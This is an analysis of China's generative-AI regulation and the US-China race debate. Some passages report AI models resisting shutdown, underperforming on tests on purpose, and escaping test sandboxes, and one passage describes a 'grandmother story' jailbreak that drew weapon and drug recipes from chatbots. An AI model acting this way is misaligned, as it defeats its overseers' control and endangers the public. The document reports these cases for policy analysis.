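A government's binding rules are better evidence than its newspapers of what it will delay. China makes companies wait before they open a chatbot to the public, but mainly so that they can check its answers. A developer that uses a model only internally can skip those checks, however capable the model is.

The main rule is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on August 15 of that year. This section explains its requirements using a hypothetical start-up in Hangzhou that has trained its own model and wants to launch a free chatbot called Pebble.

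### Launching one chatbot

The Measures don't apply while the start-up trains the model and its staff try it out. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. General laws on data, privacy and hacking still apply. The exemption has no upper limit on capability, so the start-up could use a much stronger model for its own AI research for a year without filing anything under the Measures.

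Training data is a partial exception. Once the start-up offers Pebble to the public, Article 7 requires lawful sources for its training data, respect for intellectual property, and consent or another legal basis for using personal information. The start-up has to plan for this during training, because a pirated book is hard to remove from a finished model.

Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice this includes any general chatbot open to the public. A bank's assistant for its own staff is exempt. If Pebble ran on another company's filed model, the start-up could usually complete a simpler registration with the provincial internet regulator. Because the start-up trained its own model, it has to complete the full procedure, in which the provincial office reviews the application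 and passes it to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in Beijing. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the full procedure.

The start-up carries out the security assessment itself or hires a tester. Reviewers expect the assessment to follow a technical document that TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published in February 2024. A national standard with much the same approach took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers have to be acceptable. If 1,000 questions were spread evenly across the risks, with about 32 on each, Pebble could get every question wrong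 on three risks and still pass this test, with about 97 failures.

A separate, stricter test measures refusals. Pebble must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, which cover only the first two groups of risks, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. The second limit helps keep the chatbot useful, since refusing to discuss Chinese history at all would satisfy censors but make it much less useful to everyone else.

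None of the 31 risks is about a model's ability to break into computers, help design a virus or deceive its testers. The document includes a general one-sentence request that providers pay attention to such dangers, but no test for them. A 90% pass rate would be the wrong kind of test anyway, because a model that gave out a working weapon recipe once in every hundred requests would score 99% and pass.

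The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that the CAC was also testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies with batches of questions, many of them politically sensitive. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that the company failed the first time for unclear reasons, and that the whole process took months. That delay before release is longer than any that American law imposes on a chatbot.

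Since September 2025, Pebble has also had to label what it generates, with a visible or audible notice that AI made the content and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Social media platforms must check for the hidden label and warn viewers. If a user asks for a picture without the visible label, Pebble must first get them to accept responsibility for labelling it, and must keep a record for at least six months. Labels work well with careless users, but dishonest ones can get around them, and the law professor Zou Xuegeng concedes in Guangming Daily that the tools for doing so keep improving too.

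Suppose Pebble starts producing illegal content in its second month. Article 14 requires the start-up to stop generating the content, remove it, correct the problem (for instance by retraining the model) and report to the authorities. If users are breaking the law with Pebble, the start-up must warn them, limit what they can do or cut them off, and report that too. Inspectors can demand an explanation of Pebble's training data and algorithms.

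Penalties come mostly from other laws. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticize the company publicly or order it to fix the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. The CAC said it dealt with more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules, including apps and agents, in the first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse.

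### What changed between April and July 2023

The CAC published a stricter draft on April 11, 2023, three months before the government issued the final text. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the draft into English as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*.

| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Applies to research, development and use (Art. 2) | Exempts work that does not serve the public (Art. 2) |
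| Accuracy | Output "shall be true and accurate" (Art. 4) | Providers take effective measures to make it more accurate (Art. 4) |
| Training data | Providers can ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse (Art. 7) | Providers take effective measures to improve these qualities (Art. 7) |
| Assessment and filing | Every public service, before launch (Art. 6) | Services that could sway opinion or mobilize people (Art. 17) |
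| Real names | Users must give them (Art. 9) | No such clause |
| Profiling | No profiling of users from what they type (Art. 11) | No unnecessary collection or illegal storage of personal data (Art. 11) |
| Illegal output | Filter it, and retrain within three months (Art. 15) | Stop, remove and correct it, with no three-month deadline, and report it (Art. 14) |
| Penalty where other laws are silent | Suspension or termination, plus 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | Suspension, with no fine (Art. 21) |

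The most important change concerns research, though the English translation of the draft probably overstates it. In the translation, Article 2 covers research and development as well as services provided to the public. The Chinese has no "and" between the two, so it can also mean that the rules cover research and development only when the aim is to provide a service to the public. The July text made this narrower scope explicit, which favors developers.

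Some of the other changes corrected unworkable requirements. A language model predicts likely words, so no company could guarantee that all its output is true, and a law requiring this would have made every chatbot illegal. Providers also could not have ensured the truth of their training data, which can run to trillions of words. The Star reported that the draft's data controls would have set Chinese companies back by months, because they trained their models on material from the wider internet, some of which China censors.

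Not every clause got weaker. The duty to report illegal content to the authorities was new in July. The draft's duty to check users' real names mattered less than it seems, because it only repeated what the Cybersecurity Law already said about online services. A 2024 technical document restored some control over data by instructing providers not to use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful.

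Lobbying probably contributed to the changes. Alice Zhu, a lawyer who has represented Alibaba, said in the same New York Times article, republished by The Star, that some influential technology companies had changed policies at the draft stage. The CAC issued the draft alone, but seven bodies issued the final text, including the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, and the ministries for science and industry. These bodies have growth targets, and the final text added two articles on supporting innovation, chips and shared computing power.

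China regulated public chatbots before their full release, rather than following "development first, governance later". Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on August 31, sixteen days after the Measures took effect. The episode is also a fair answer to the claim that lawmakers must wait for real use before they can write sensible rules. The CAC wrote a bad rule early, companies objected, and the government fixed most of it before it could do any damage.

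However, the change exempted non-public work from the Measures altogether, though regulators could have kept a light requirement for research, such as reporting very large training runs. As a result, the Measures do not apply to a model kept inside a company until it is released.

The draft also required an assessment "before" a company served the public, but Article 17 of the final text doesn't say when the assessment has to happen. Companies still have to do it first, because a 2018 rule requires a security report before this kind of service goes online, and the CAC enforces that order in practice. The clearest pre-release check in Chinese AI law therefore rests on an older rule about online information, which partly explains why the check covers little besides information.

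In December 2025, regulators proposed another ambitious set of rules, this time for companion chatbots. According to The Star, the draft again required government-approved training data. It also required companies to build emotional profiles of users so they could step in when someone seemed likely to harm themselves. Analysts said several provisions would be technically hard to follow.

### Fines, courts and the missing AI law

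The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, was China's first national law with an article on AI safety and development. That article, Article 20, makes the state responsible for supporting research and supervising safety, but it doesn't require developers to test anything or give regulators the power to stop a training run.

The law's new fines are more concrete. A company can be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), an amount Tencent took in roughly every eight minutes in 2024. Suspending a popular service would hurt a large company far more. The people directly responsible can also be fined up to 1 million yuan each, which may have more effect because a manager can't treat a personal fine as a business expense.

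When the Supreme People's Court issued its 24-article opinion on AI disputes on September 7, 2026, it noted that China had not yet passed a dedicated AI law and said it was making full use of existing ones. Under the opinion, an injured person usually has to show that a company was at fault, unless another law sets a stricter standard. In Legal Daily, the law professor Sun Haoliang explained that self-driving cars fall under product liability because they can physically injure people, while chatbots mostly produce information.

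The People's Daily (人民日报) reported that the court wanted to avoid placing too heavy a liability on the industry at an early stage. People who would regulate only after deployment use similar reasoning. But according to the court's newspaper, members of its adjudication committee wanted judges to curb companies' profit motive and make them take more responsibility for safety, a view they expressed during drafting.

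Early cases have differed on whether providers are liable for chatbots' false answers. In the first Chinese lawsuit over an AI "hallucination" (a confident false answer), a chatbot gave a user wrong information about a college and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. The court ruled that the company owed nothing. In another case, the provider was liable for a criminal accusation its chatbot had made up.

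Article 8 of the opinion explains how victims can get an injunction before a trial. In an example from China Youth Daily, someone whose face appears in AI-made pornography can ask a judge to order both the user and the AI company to act at once. The court's reason was that this kind of harm spreads fast, costs almost nothing to cause and is hard to reverse, so a lawsuit afterwards comes too late. The same reasoning would justify early action against a dangerous model, but a judge can issue an injunction only when somebody can identify a victim.

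The opinion is also lenient toward open source. According to the court's own account, judges should weigh the circumstances and grant appropriate exemptions, and they may find no liability where someone gives away a code module and has disclosed its function and security risks. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University overstated this as "open source, no liability" in an interview by the state broadcaster, 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), where he also repeated the slogan that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity. The court's exemption is sensible for a few hundred lines of code, but if judges apply it to the published weights of a frontier model, it will remove one of the few legal reasons for a developer to hesitate before a release it can't undo.

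The court's advisers disagreed too strongly about whether AI output can have copyright and whether companies may train on copyrighted work without permission, so the court did not address either question. It plans to gain experience from cases first. Waiting to regulate is most defensible in situations like this, where the harm is mostly financial and a later ruling can order payment.

China has been working toward a general AI law for years. The State Council listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but not for 2025. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Research is an early stage of lawmaking, though Chen Yixin's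 September essay called for faster work on specific AI laws, according to China Daily.

### Three versions of a voluntary framework

China's most detailed official writing on loss of control is in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which companies are not required to follow. TC260 publishes the framework under the CAC's guidance. Version 1.0 came out on September 9, 2024, and SESEC, a European standards project in China, dates version 2.0 to September 15, 2025. The newest version came out on September 14, 2026, according to 网信中国's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the CAC's announcement.

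TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) listed loss of control last among its risks, under ethics, and treated it as a future concern. It warned that AI might someday acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from people. Its countermeasures for ethical risks were limited to emergency controls for AI in key sectors and data filtering to prevent discrimination.

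Version 2.0 took the danger more seriously. It described a sudden leap in intelligence that might come before an AI system seeks power, and made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report that it recommended human control over final decisions, along with "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations. It also warned that terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and was the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open-weight models. It offered little response to those risks beyond saying that someone should assess how flaws spread from one model to another.

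TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) still lists AI escaping human control among the wider risks to society, but it now also treats disobedient behavior as a flaw in today's models. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, performed worse on purpose when they recognized a test, and broke out of isolation into real outside systems to improve their scores. The last behavior closely matches the break-ins that American companies disclosed in the summer. The framework also warns that agents with a legitimate task may launch cyberattacks of their own accord, and an appendix covers how to manage the risks of agents. The preface says that AI is beginning to improve itself and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will go beyond their control.

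The ranking of goals has changed less. The first version gave priority to innovative development, and the third still calls it the "first priority" (第一要务), while making risk prevention both the starting point and the ultimate goal. A company could cite that sentence to justify moving quickly, as could a regulator trying to stop it.

Sheehan and Singer say that version 2.0 is not a binding regulation, and neither is version 3.0. In 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches at the China University of Political Science and Law, called it a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company. Non-binding documents can still constrain companies in China. The technical document behind Pebble's assessment isn't a law either, but a company that ignores it will struggle to complete its filing. TC260 can also act quickly. Four months after version 1.0, it published a draft list of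 the technical standards needed to carry out that version, and the labelling standards were in force by the following September.

Some proposals have gone longer without being adopted. The first version suggested registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning power passed a certain threshold, and requiring protection throughout their life cycle, from design to maintenance. Such a rule would cover a model based on its capabilities, even if no customer ever used it. Two years later, the filing duty still depended on whether a service reached the public.

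In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies went further on agents by issuing new guidelines. According to Reuters, these require developers to improve at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents, and list "operational loss of control" as a risk. The requirement to improve is hard to enforce without a standard for how well developers must do these things.

Three days after version 3.0 came out, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology center, said in 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needed regular professional testing to find poisoned training data and back doors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. In the same report, Li Yangchun of a CAC research institute said that China had built a system combining companies' own assessments, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. These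 statements are consistent if the system exists but doesn't yet test these things routinely. The regulator's own staff have then admitted a serious gap, because guardrails are the main thing that stops a public chatbot from helping a criminal.

### Seventy percent by 2027

Officials have set much firmer numerical targets for adoption. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. The plan's targets for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications are adoption rates above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The wording of the first target is narrower than the 70% of the whole economy and society that critics sometimes describe. But the plan doesn't define what the percentage is measured against, so a province has a good deal of freedom to decide that it has met the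 target.

Science and Technology Daily's *Establishing a Multi-Party Co-Governance Pattern to Promote the Safe and Orderly Development* (2025) notes that "upholding security and controllability" is one of the plan's four principles. The article calls on companies to make AI explainable, test it against attacks and reduce false answers. It also says that better technology will resolve the risks systematically, an optimistic assumption about dangers that grow with the technology. The plan has no safety target to match the 70% target, such as a share of models tested by outsiders, so officials who have to report a figure each year will naturally work hardest on the goal that has one.

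The National Development and Reform Commission coordinates AI Plus, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes AI in factories, and local governments compete to announce new uses. The CAC runs the filings and guides the standards through TC260. The public security and state security ministries deal with crime, espionage and threats to the party. These roles overlap, since the industry ministry also has research institutes that test models, and the CAC helped write the innovation clauses in the 2023 Measures. Still, the CAC, an internet regulator that has mainly controlled information, has the clearest power to delay a chatbot, and no agency has an equally clear duty to delay a model for being too good at hacking.

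Regulators can restrain a favored industry, so AI Plus doesn't always take priority. In March 2025, three university students died in a crash while using the "assisted-driving" mode of a Xiaomi car. Chinese carmakers had expected approval for more advanced systems that year and had begun preparing to mass-produce the vehicles, but officials slowed the approvals, The Star reported. In this case, regulators tightened the rules after people had died.

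### Which risks wait until after release

The balance looks quite different from one danger to another.

| Risk | Binding checks before public release | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Banned political content | Question tests, refusal tests and filing | Removal, retraining, suspension |
| Deepfakes and impersonation | Labels built into the service | Injunctions, damages, punishment |
| Misuse of personal data | Rules on training data | Deletion, fines, lawsuits |
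| Help with weapons or hacking | Only as banned content, with no test of the underlying ability | Action against the user; possible suspension of the service |
| Loss of control | None specific to the danger | General cybersecurity and criminal law, once a system has done damage |

China practices something like concurrent oversight for content, and chatbots must pass a check before release. For dangerous abilities, it relies mostly on voluntary measures before release and punishment afterwards. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment drew a similar contrast in a New York Times article republished by The Star. California's law makes companies plan for an AI system that escapes human control or causes many deaths, while China's rules concentrate on information and data. However, California doesn't check those plans before release, as China does with chatbots. A country that wanted to combine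 the two approaches would require a check before release that covers the dangers in California's law.

The two kinds of risk overlap, because a recipe for a nerve agent is also illegal content. But testing a model's answers doesn't remove the underlying knowledge from the model, and someone who rephrases the question or retrains a downloaded copy may still extract it. The 2023 Measures define a provider as someone who offers a generative AI service, including through a programming interface. They have no specific provision on publishing a model's weights.

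Alex Colville, a researcher at China Media Project, reported in late 2025 that rephrasing requests got DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to give instructions for making fentanyl, anthrax and explosives after about five minutes. He used an old trick of asking for the recipe as a grandmother's bedtime story. OpenAI had blocked the trick long before, and it closed the project's accounts after a single such prompt. Colville asked why China was behind the United States despite having much more AI regulation, and concluded that growth and national strategy override safety in China when they conflict.

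The evidence for the first half of this claim is decent, though it comes from a few prompts in English and Colville doesn't explain how he checked that the recipes would work. A chatbot that offers temperatures for growing anthrax has failed even if the temperatures are wrong. DeepSeek also reported in its own technical papers that people could trick its model up to three times as often as comparable ones. Colville's explanation is less certain. Chinese regulators may have tested for what they cared about most, in Chinese, and left the rest to companies with smaller safety teams. Either way, the comparison is a reason not to judge a country's safety by how many rules it has, since OpenAI closed this gap without a law requiring it.

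Chinese companies have made voluntary promises too. In May 2024, Zhipu AI joined an international set of commitments at a summit in Seoul, which asked developers to publish the level of risk at which they would stop. It had not done so by the February 2025 deadline. In December 2024, a year before Colville's test, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed commitments drawn up by an industry alliance under a state research institute. They promised to create safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect data and be more open about what their models can and can't do. These promises are reasonable and similar to Western ones, but they didn't give anyone outside the companies the power to check compliance or impose a penalty.

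No national body fills this gap. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, calls itself China's counterpart to the government safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that its main job was to represent China in discussions abroad, and that it didn't seem designed to test frontier models itself. The association is a network of existing institutions centered on Tsinghua University, and its exact relationship with the government is unclear. Several members, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, test models for catastrophic risks, but membership doesn't give them the power to delay a release if they find something alarming.

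The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, is more hopeful. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements from Chinese leaders, diplomats and scientists since 2017. In 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations called for checks throughout an AI system's life and for people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI takes these statements as signs that China wants to coordinate with other countries on the risks of AI. They are good evidence that China is willing to talk, especially since they began well before the break-ins of 2026. But few of them mention a duty on any Chinese company, and several come from scientists who don't speak for the state.

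China Media Project's account more accurately describes the rules as they stood in late 2026. MIRI's evidence is more useful for judging what Beijing might accept later. On that question, the changes in the Framework and the State Council's call in June for better testing and certification are encouraging. A Chinese model has already shown behavior that such testing could cover. In August, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got past the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, Reuters reported. None of the 31 risks in the 2024 assessment document would lead a reviewer to look for that. The CAC could add a test for it without creating a new institution, because companies must already submit their chatbots to the CAC before launch. Covering models that companies never offer to the public would require changing Article 2.

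## Whether competition between countries justifies governing later

Chinese officials might hesitate to extend the Measures to unreleased models for fear that American developers would pull further ahead. American politicians fear being overtaken. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said in September 2026 that Congress would not lead the charge on regulating AI safety, and that losing the AI lead to China would be a "national security threat". The state-run Global Times reported his remarks in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen Qingrui, 2026).

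Johnson was making a version of the race argument. According to this argument, a country that governs first slows its own developers, a less careful rival takes the lead, and the world ends up less safe than if the careful country had regulated later. The argument is compatible with AI being dangerous, so someone who accepts every premise of the case for early oversight could still accept it.

### Two countries, two choices

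Suppose two countries each choose whether to govern AI now or later. Let *c* be the direct cost of the rules, and let *L* be the amount a country loses and its rival gains when only that country slows down. Let *d* be the damage that a country's ungoverned AI does at home, and *e* the damage it does in the other country. If both govern now, each gets −*c*. If both wait, each gets −*d* − *e*. If only one governs now, it gets −*c* − *L* − *e* and the other gets *L* − *d*.

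With *c* = 1, *L* = 4, *d* = 3 and *e* = 3, the payoffs are as follows, with country A's first.

| | B governs now | B governs later |
|---|---|---|
| **A governs now** | −1, −1 | −8, 1 |
| **A governs later** | 1, −8 | −6, −6 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, Country A does better by waiting to govern AI, whatever Country B does. A gets 1 instead of −1 if B governs now, and −6 instead of −8 if B waits. B faces the same choice, so both wait and get −6, though each would get −1 if both governed now.

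In general, waiting is better against a rival that governs if *L* − *d* > −*c*, and against a rival that waits if −*d* − *e* > −*c* − *L* − *e*. Both conditions reduce to

*c* + *L* > *d*

The race argument therefore works when a country loses a lot by holding back and the other side doesn't hold back too. The damage done abroad, *e*, no longer appears because a country that considers only its own interests ignores it.

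The conclusion changes if a country values its own safety more. If *d* rises to 6, governing now is better whatever the rival does (−1 against −2, and −8 against −9). Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, thinks both countries are partly in this position. He points out in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests* that a one-party state does not want an AI agent to steal government data or spread material it dislikes. The American break-ins fit his view, since the most serious one hit Hugging Face, itself an American company.

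Less burdensome rules also change the result. If a rule has a *c* of 0.5 and reduces a country's lead by only 1 unit, *c* + *L* is 1.5. That is below the original *d* of 3, so the country should adopt the rule even if its rival never does.

Verification works differently, by letting each side restrain itself only as long as the other does. Suppose both agree to govern now, and each will drop its rules if it catches the other cheating. If the chance of catching a cheater in time is *v*, a cheater can expect (1 − *v*) × 1 + *v* × (−6), or 1 − 7*v*. An honest country gets −1. Cheating is the better choice only if *v* is below 2/7, about 29%, so with these numbers inspectors could miss most cheating and still deter it. But they have to catch the rest in time, because a government that finds out a year later may already have lost the lead.

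The claim that the world ends up less safe needs separate support. In the table, the two countries together lose 12 if both wait and 7 if only one governs. One careful country is therefore better for the world than none, though worse for that country. The world would be less safe only if the careless country, once in the lead, did more than 5 units of extra harm. That is possible if, for example, it used its lead to dominate others by force.

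### How much of a lead there is to lose

Published estimates suggest that the United States leads China by months, although President Trump says it is "leading China by a lot". In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models in general lag by six to seven months in cybersecurity, so the lag depends on the skill.

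In the Fudan University report *全球人工智能治理趋势*, Yao Xu and colleagues (2026) cite a Stanford estimate that the top American model led the top Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026, down from a very large lead in 2023. That is a difference in test performance, so it doesn't show how many months ahead the American model was. All of these figures also leave out unreleased models. The leading American companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, so the true gap may be larger.

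The estimates show roughly how much of the lead a rule would take up. If the lead is 90 days, Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research takes up about 16% of it, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would take up two-thirds or all of it. In cybersecurity, where the lead is about 195 days, the 60-to-90-day wait would take up 31% to 46%. The delays also add up if each new generation of models has to wait and the rival's models don't. Chinese developers learn from American models, so delaying American developers would also slow Chinese ones a little, but probably not enough to offset the lost lead.

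Competition makes it hard for one country to sustain a long compulsory wait on its own. But checking whether a test machine can reach the internet takes only a few hours, which is an acceptable delay under any plausible estimate of the country's lead over its rivals.

Trump's position is hard to defend whether the American lead is large or small. If it is large, the United States has time for some safety work. If it is small, his export policy is odd, because Yao and colleagues report that his administration loosened limits on sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China after American companies lobbied for it. Supporters say the sales keep China dependent on American technology. That may be true, but a government willing to sell its rival better chips for commercial reasons can't easily argue that it can't give up even a week of its lead for safety.

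The value of a lead also depends on how AI develops and spreads. If AI spreads slowly, as electricity did, a three-month lead will matter to a few companies but hardly affect the balance of power. If AI systems begin to improve themselves without human help, the same lead could be decisive. But in that case the leader would also be the first to risk losing control, so *d* would rise along with *L*. Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan University, told the Global Times that a winner-takes-all approach could leave the major powers without the basic safeguards to keep pace with the technology.

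It is also unclear whether China or the United States is less careful. A trick that OpenAI had already blocked worked on Chinese chatbots, but most of the known break-ins of 2026 involved American models. Only China has national checks on models before release.

### What China's content rules show about speed

The American lead over China in AI shrank greatly in the two and a half years after China's pre-release rules for chatbots took effect. So a country can make companies wait months for approval and still catch up quickly, which is evidence against the claim that any binding rule makes a country lose the race.

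But nobody knows how fast Chinese companies would have moved without the rules. Followers can also advance faster than leaders because the leaders have already shown what works. American limits on chip exports were holding China back during the same years, so the effect of China's own rules is even harder to isolate.

How much a rule slows AI development depends mostly on the kind of rule. Because China's checks cover only public services, a company's researchers can train the next model while the last one waits for approval. Asking a model about banned content is also much cheaper than having experts spend weeks testing whether it can help with biological weapons. China's experience is decent evidence that a check on release need not slow research much, but it doesn't show how much a pause in training would.

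### From the July letter to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation at a summit in May 2026. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described plans for the first official AI dialogue between the two countries under Trump. A week later, on July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to back an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted governments to be able to slow development, which is a smaller request than asking them to slow it.

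The heads of their companies went further on September 12, when Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported a coordinated slowdown, Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar (2026) report in *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*. Amodei's essay predicted that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers agreed to slow down. Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* that Amodei said pacing AI development worldwide "will require cooperation with China". He also called a Chinese lead a "grave danger" and wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.

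Trump answered the next day. He accepted that there could be "guardrails" but named none, and blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". His main reason for not slowing down was that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

China replied on September 14, when foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*, 2026). The Global Times had already dismissed Amodei's essay in an editorial. But when asked about the risks on September 15, Guo called for countries to "promptly strengthen safeguards" to stop AI from getting out of control, and said no single country or company could find effective solutions by itself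 (Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026).

That same day, Garekar (2026) wrote in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that major safety legislation or global cooperation looked unlikely before a serious incident. If so, the race would lead to "development first, governance later" without any government choosing it as a policy.

Xi was in Washington from September 23 to 25. The White House said afterwards that the two countries would hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the American text with the Chinese one, which is nearly identical but uses "AI". Both governments promised another round of talks in or before November and a channel to communicate about AI incidents.

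Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that before the summit, officials had discussed sharing information on risks and giving early warning of threats. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government had explained which incidents would justify using the reporting channel or what each would tell the other. The two militaries are also to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

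On September 26, Trump said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He compared fears about AI to climate change, which he calls a hoax, and ruled out working with China on the technology itself. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump also said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

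The next day Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said both leaders had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). Voice of America found that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. By contrast, when President Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House put that in writing.

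Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the new agreement would work. The details matter because, as the Fudan report warns, the person nominally in charge of many weapons systems only approves what the machine has already recommended and has little real chance to intervene. An army could keep Bessent's promise by having one officer approve hundreds of machine recommendations a day.

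### Whether a slowdown would lock in the American lead

China's main objection is that slowdown proposals are a way for the leading country to stay ahead. Xin Qiang said AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages" or hold back other countries. Asia Times reported in July that Chinese commentators thought Washington had sought talks only because it feared losing its lead.

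Amodei's proposal gives them good reason to say so. According to the Global Times, citing Reuters, he wanted democracies to slow down only as much as they could while preserving the American lead. Combined with chip controls, this would make everyone's safety depend on China accepting second place. No Chinese government would agree to that, and neither would an American one if the positions were reversed.

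The objection doesn't apply to every kind of limit. Suppose American models score 100 and Chinese models 90, and both gain 40 points a year, which puts China three months behind. Freezing both countries' models would make the 10-point gap permanent. If both countries instead accept a ceiling of 120, the American models reach it in six months and the Chinese models catch up three months later. China therefore has a fair complaint about a freeze or continued chip controls, but much less reason to oppose a common ceiling. The United States would find the ceiling harder to accept because it would lose its lead.

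A selfish motive also doesn't make a warning false. Amodei's company would benefit if China fell behind, but that isn't evidence about whether AI agents could take over the internet.

China's other objection is that developing countries have a right to develop. The United Nations General Assembly declared this right in 1986, and only the United States voted against it. The claim has substance when applied to AI. Yao and colleagues write that only about 1,500 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have enough digital text to train a model on, and that poorer countries may supply data and buy services while others write the rules. China also has an interest in speaking for these countries. By July it had formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly developing ones, and its companies supply many of the models they use.

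But a country can benefit from AI without training a frontier model. A clinic in Malaysia needs a reliable model that understands Malay, and a limit on the largest training runs in China and the United States would barely affect that clinic. Limits on publishing weights could do more harm. Malaysia's national AI platform is built on open models from the Chinese company Zhipu. Local engineers can adapt these models and run them on their own servers. A ban on open weights would make such countries depend on foreign companies that could raise prices or cut off access.

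The fairest rule would restrict only the weights of models with proven dangerous abilities and leave the rest open. Poorer countries would still lose access to the restricted weights, perhaps for years, if nobody found a safe way to publish them. But these countries also have fewer security specialists to fend off an attack, and a right to develop doesn't include a right to endanger other countries. Yao and colleagues warn that companies may move training to places with loose rules, which could push governments to compete by weakening their own. Common minimum rules would also help poorer countries by reducing that pressure.

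### Acting alone and acting together

Each measure can be judged by what it would cost a country whose rival did nothing.

| Measure | Worth doing alone? | How the other country could check |
|---|---|---|
| Containing tests and watching the logs | Yes | No check needed |
| Reporting serious incidents to the home government | Yes | Compare reports through the new channel |
| Testing for dangerous abilities before release | Yes, if it takes weeks | Test the released model |
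| Keeping dangerous weights private | Partly, since a rival can publish its own | Watch what companies publish |
| Waiting months before a model helps build the next | Only while the lead lasts | Inspectors inside companies |
| Limits on frontier training | No | Chip counts, power use and inspectors |
| Human control of military decisions | Partly, for a country's own forces | Very hard, because software can change overnight |

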